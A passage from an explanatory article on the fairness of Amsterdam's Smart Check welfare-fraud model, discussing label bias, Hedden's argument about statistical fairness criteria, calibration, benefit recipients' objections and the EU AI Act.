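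Raising the cutoff would not have explained the new bias and might not have removed it. The labels, which came from past decisions, are one possible source of bias. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whom the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such decisions would learn their biases. Tests against the same labels would not reveal those biases, as with biased arrest records. If investigators had judged foreign applicants more harshly, the measured false positive share would understate the harm to those applicants.

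The choice of whom to investigate may also have distorted the data. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, as their error pattern suggests, more of the investigated Dutch applicants would have had sound applications. The base rate of 47 percent for Dutch applicants, against 60 percent for others, could then reflect the caseworkers' bias rather than a difference between the groups. The model would have learned to rate Dutch applicants as safer because caseworkers had been too suspicious of them.

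Neither possibility fully explains why the bias reversed after reweighting. To find out, the city could have investigated a random sample of new applications, flagged or not, and had several people judge each one without knowing the applicant's nationality. That would have put some people through needless investigations to test fairness.

The city's handbook has teams consider whether they trust their labels, and says they generally can. If they can't, the decision tree leads to "counterfactual fairness", a test of whether the model's output would change if a person had, say, a different nationality. This test requires agreement on how nationality affects income, housing and everything else in the records. The handbook says such agreement is hard to reach, but that difficulty does not make ordinary error rates trustworthy when the labels are unreliable.

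### Is a gap in error rates unfair?

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that almost none of these measures has to be equal for a prediction to be fair. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then go to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm ignores the rooms and predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50 percent, which is the best any algorithm could do.

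| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predicted | 12 | 10 |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
| False positive share | 15% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |

The base rates are equal, so the usual explanation for such gaps does not apply. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there have nearly even odds. It would fail Amsterdam's test even though it treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

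Hedden considers eleven criteria and rejects all except calibration. If the same score meant different things in the two rooms, anyone using it would have a reason to treat people differently depending on their room. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper in which she and three colleagues accept Hedden's argument but doubt that it applies to most real systems. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a model like Smart Check scores a person based on what happened to other people with similar records. An applicant with four registered addresses gets a higher score if earlier applicants with four addresses had faulty applications. Equal error rates might still be a requirement for predictions of this kind.

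Hedden anticipates part of this reply. He asks readers to imagine a calibrated model that predicts something real, such as loan defaults, from any features they like, and then to divide the people between two rooms at random. Error rates can differ between the rooms without the model being unfair to anyone because of their room. But nationality is not assigned at random. It can affect where people live, how often they move and how officials treat them, and Hedden accepts that a gap between such groups may be evidence of unfairness.

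Hedden argues convincingly that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove a prediction unfair. But Amsterdam compared them to find out who would bear the burden of needless investigations, and someone can think a prediction fair and still want that burden shared. Hedden himself separates a prediction from the decisions based on it. The false positive share is therefore easier to defend as a rule for distributing harm than as a test for bias.

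Calibration would not have solved the city's problem either. The American hospital score was calibrated on cost but not on illness, and a score calibrated on Amsterdam's labels would have reproduced any flaws in them. Relaxing calibration slightly may at least remove its mathematical conflict with equal error rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition called "spanning", which keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equal false positive and true positive rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

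### What benefit recipients thought

In autumn 2021, the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the developers to drop some features, including age, but opposed the project as a whole. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It said that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

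Low fraud rates make it harder for a model to flag applications accurately. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 60 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest, it will flag 18 people correctly and 97 wrongly. Smart Check screened for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so its base rate was probably higher.

The council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human to decide a benefits claim and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to choose the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate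 guesses. A right to appeal to a human increased trust only slightly.

The surveys were about decisions on benefits rather than investigations, and none took place in the Netherlands. They still suggest a problem with letting officials choose a fairness measure for recipients. Many of the British participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was just as fast and accurate, and adjusting error rates would not satisfy that preference.

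The EU's AI Act will require more checks on systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, which it treats as high-risk. Operators will have to register these systems with the European Commission. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for benefit systems until December 2027. Amsterdam had already entered Smart Check in a public register, assessed its effect on human rights and tested it for bias. Those steps made the system easier to scrutinise, but only a trial on real applicants showed that it did not work.

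De Zwart suggested that the city look for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A model for this would also make mistakes, possibly more often for some groups than for others, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than an investigation.
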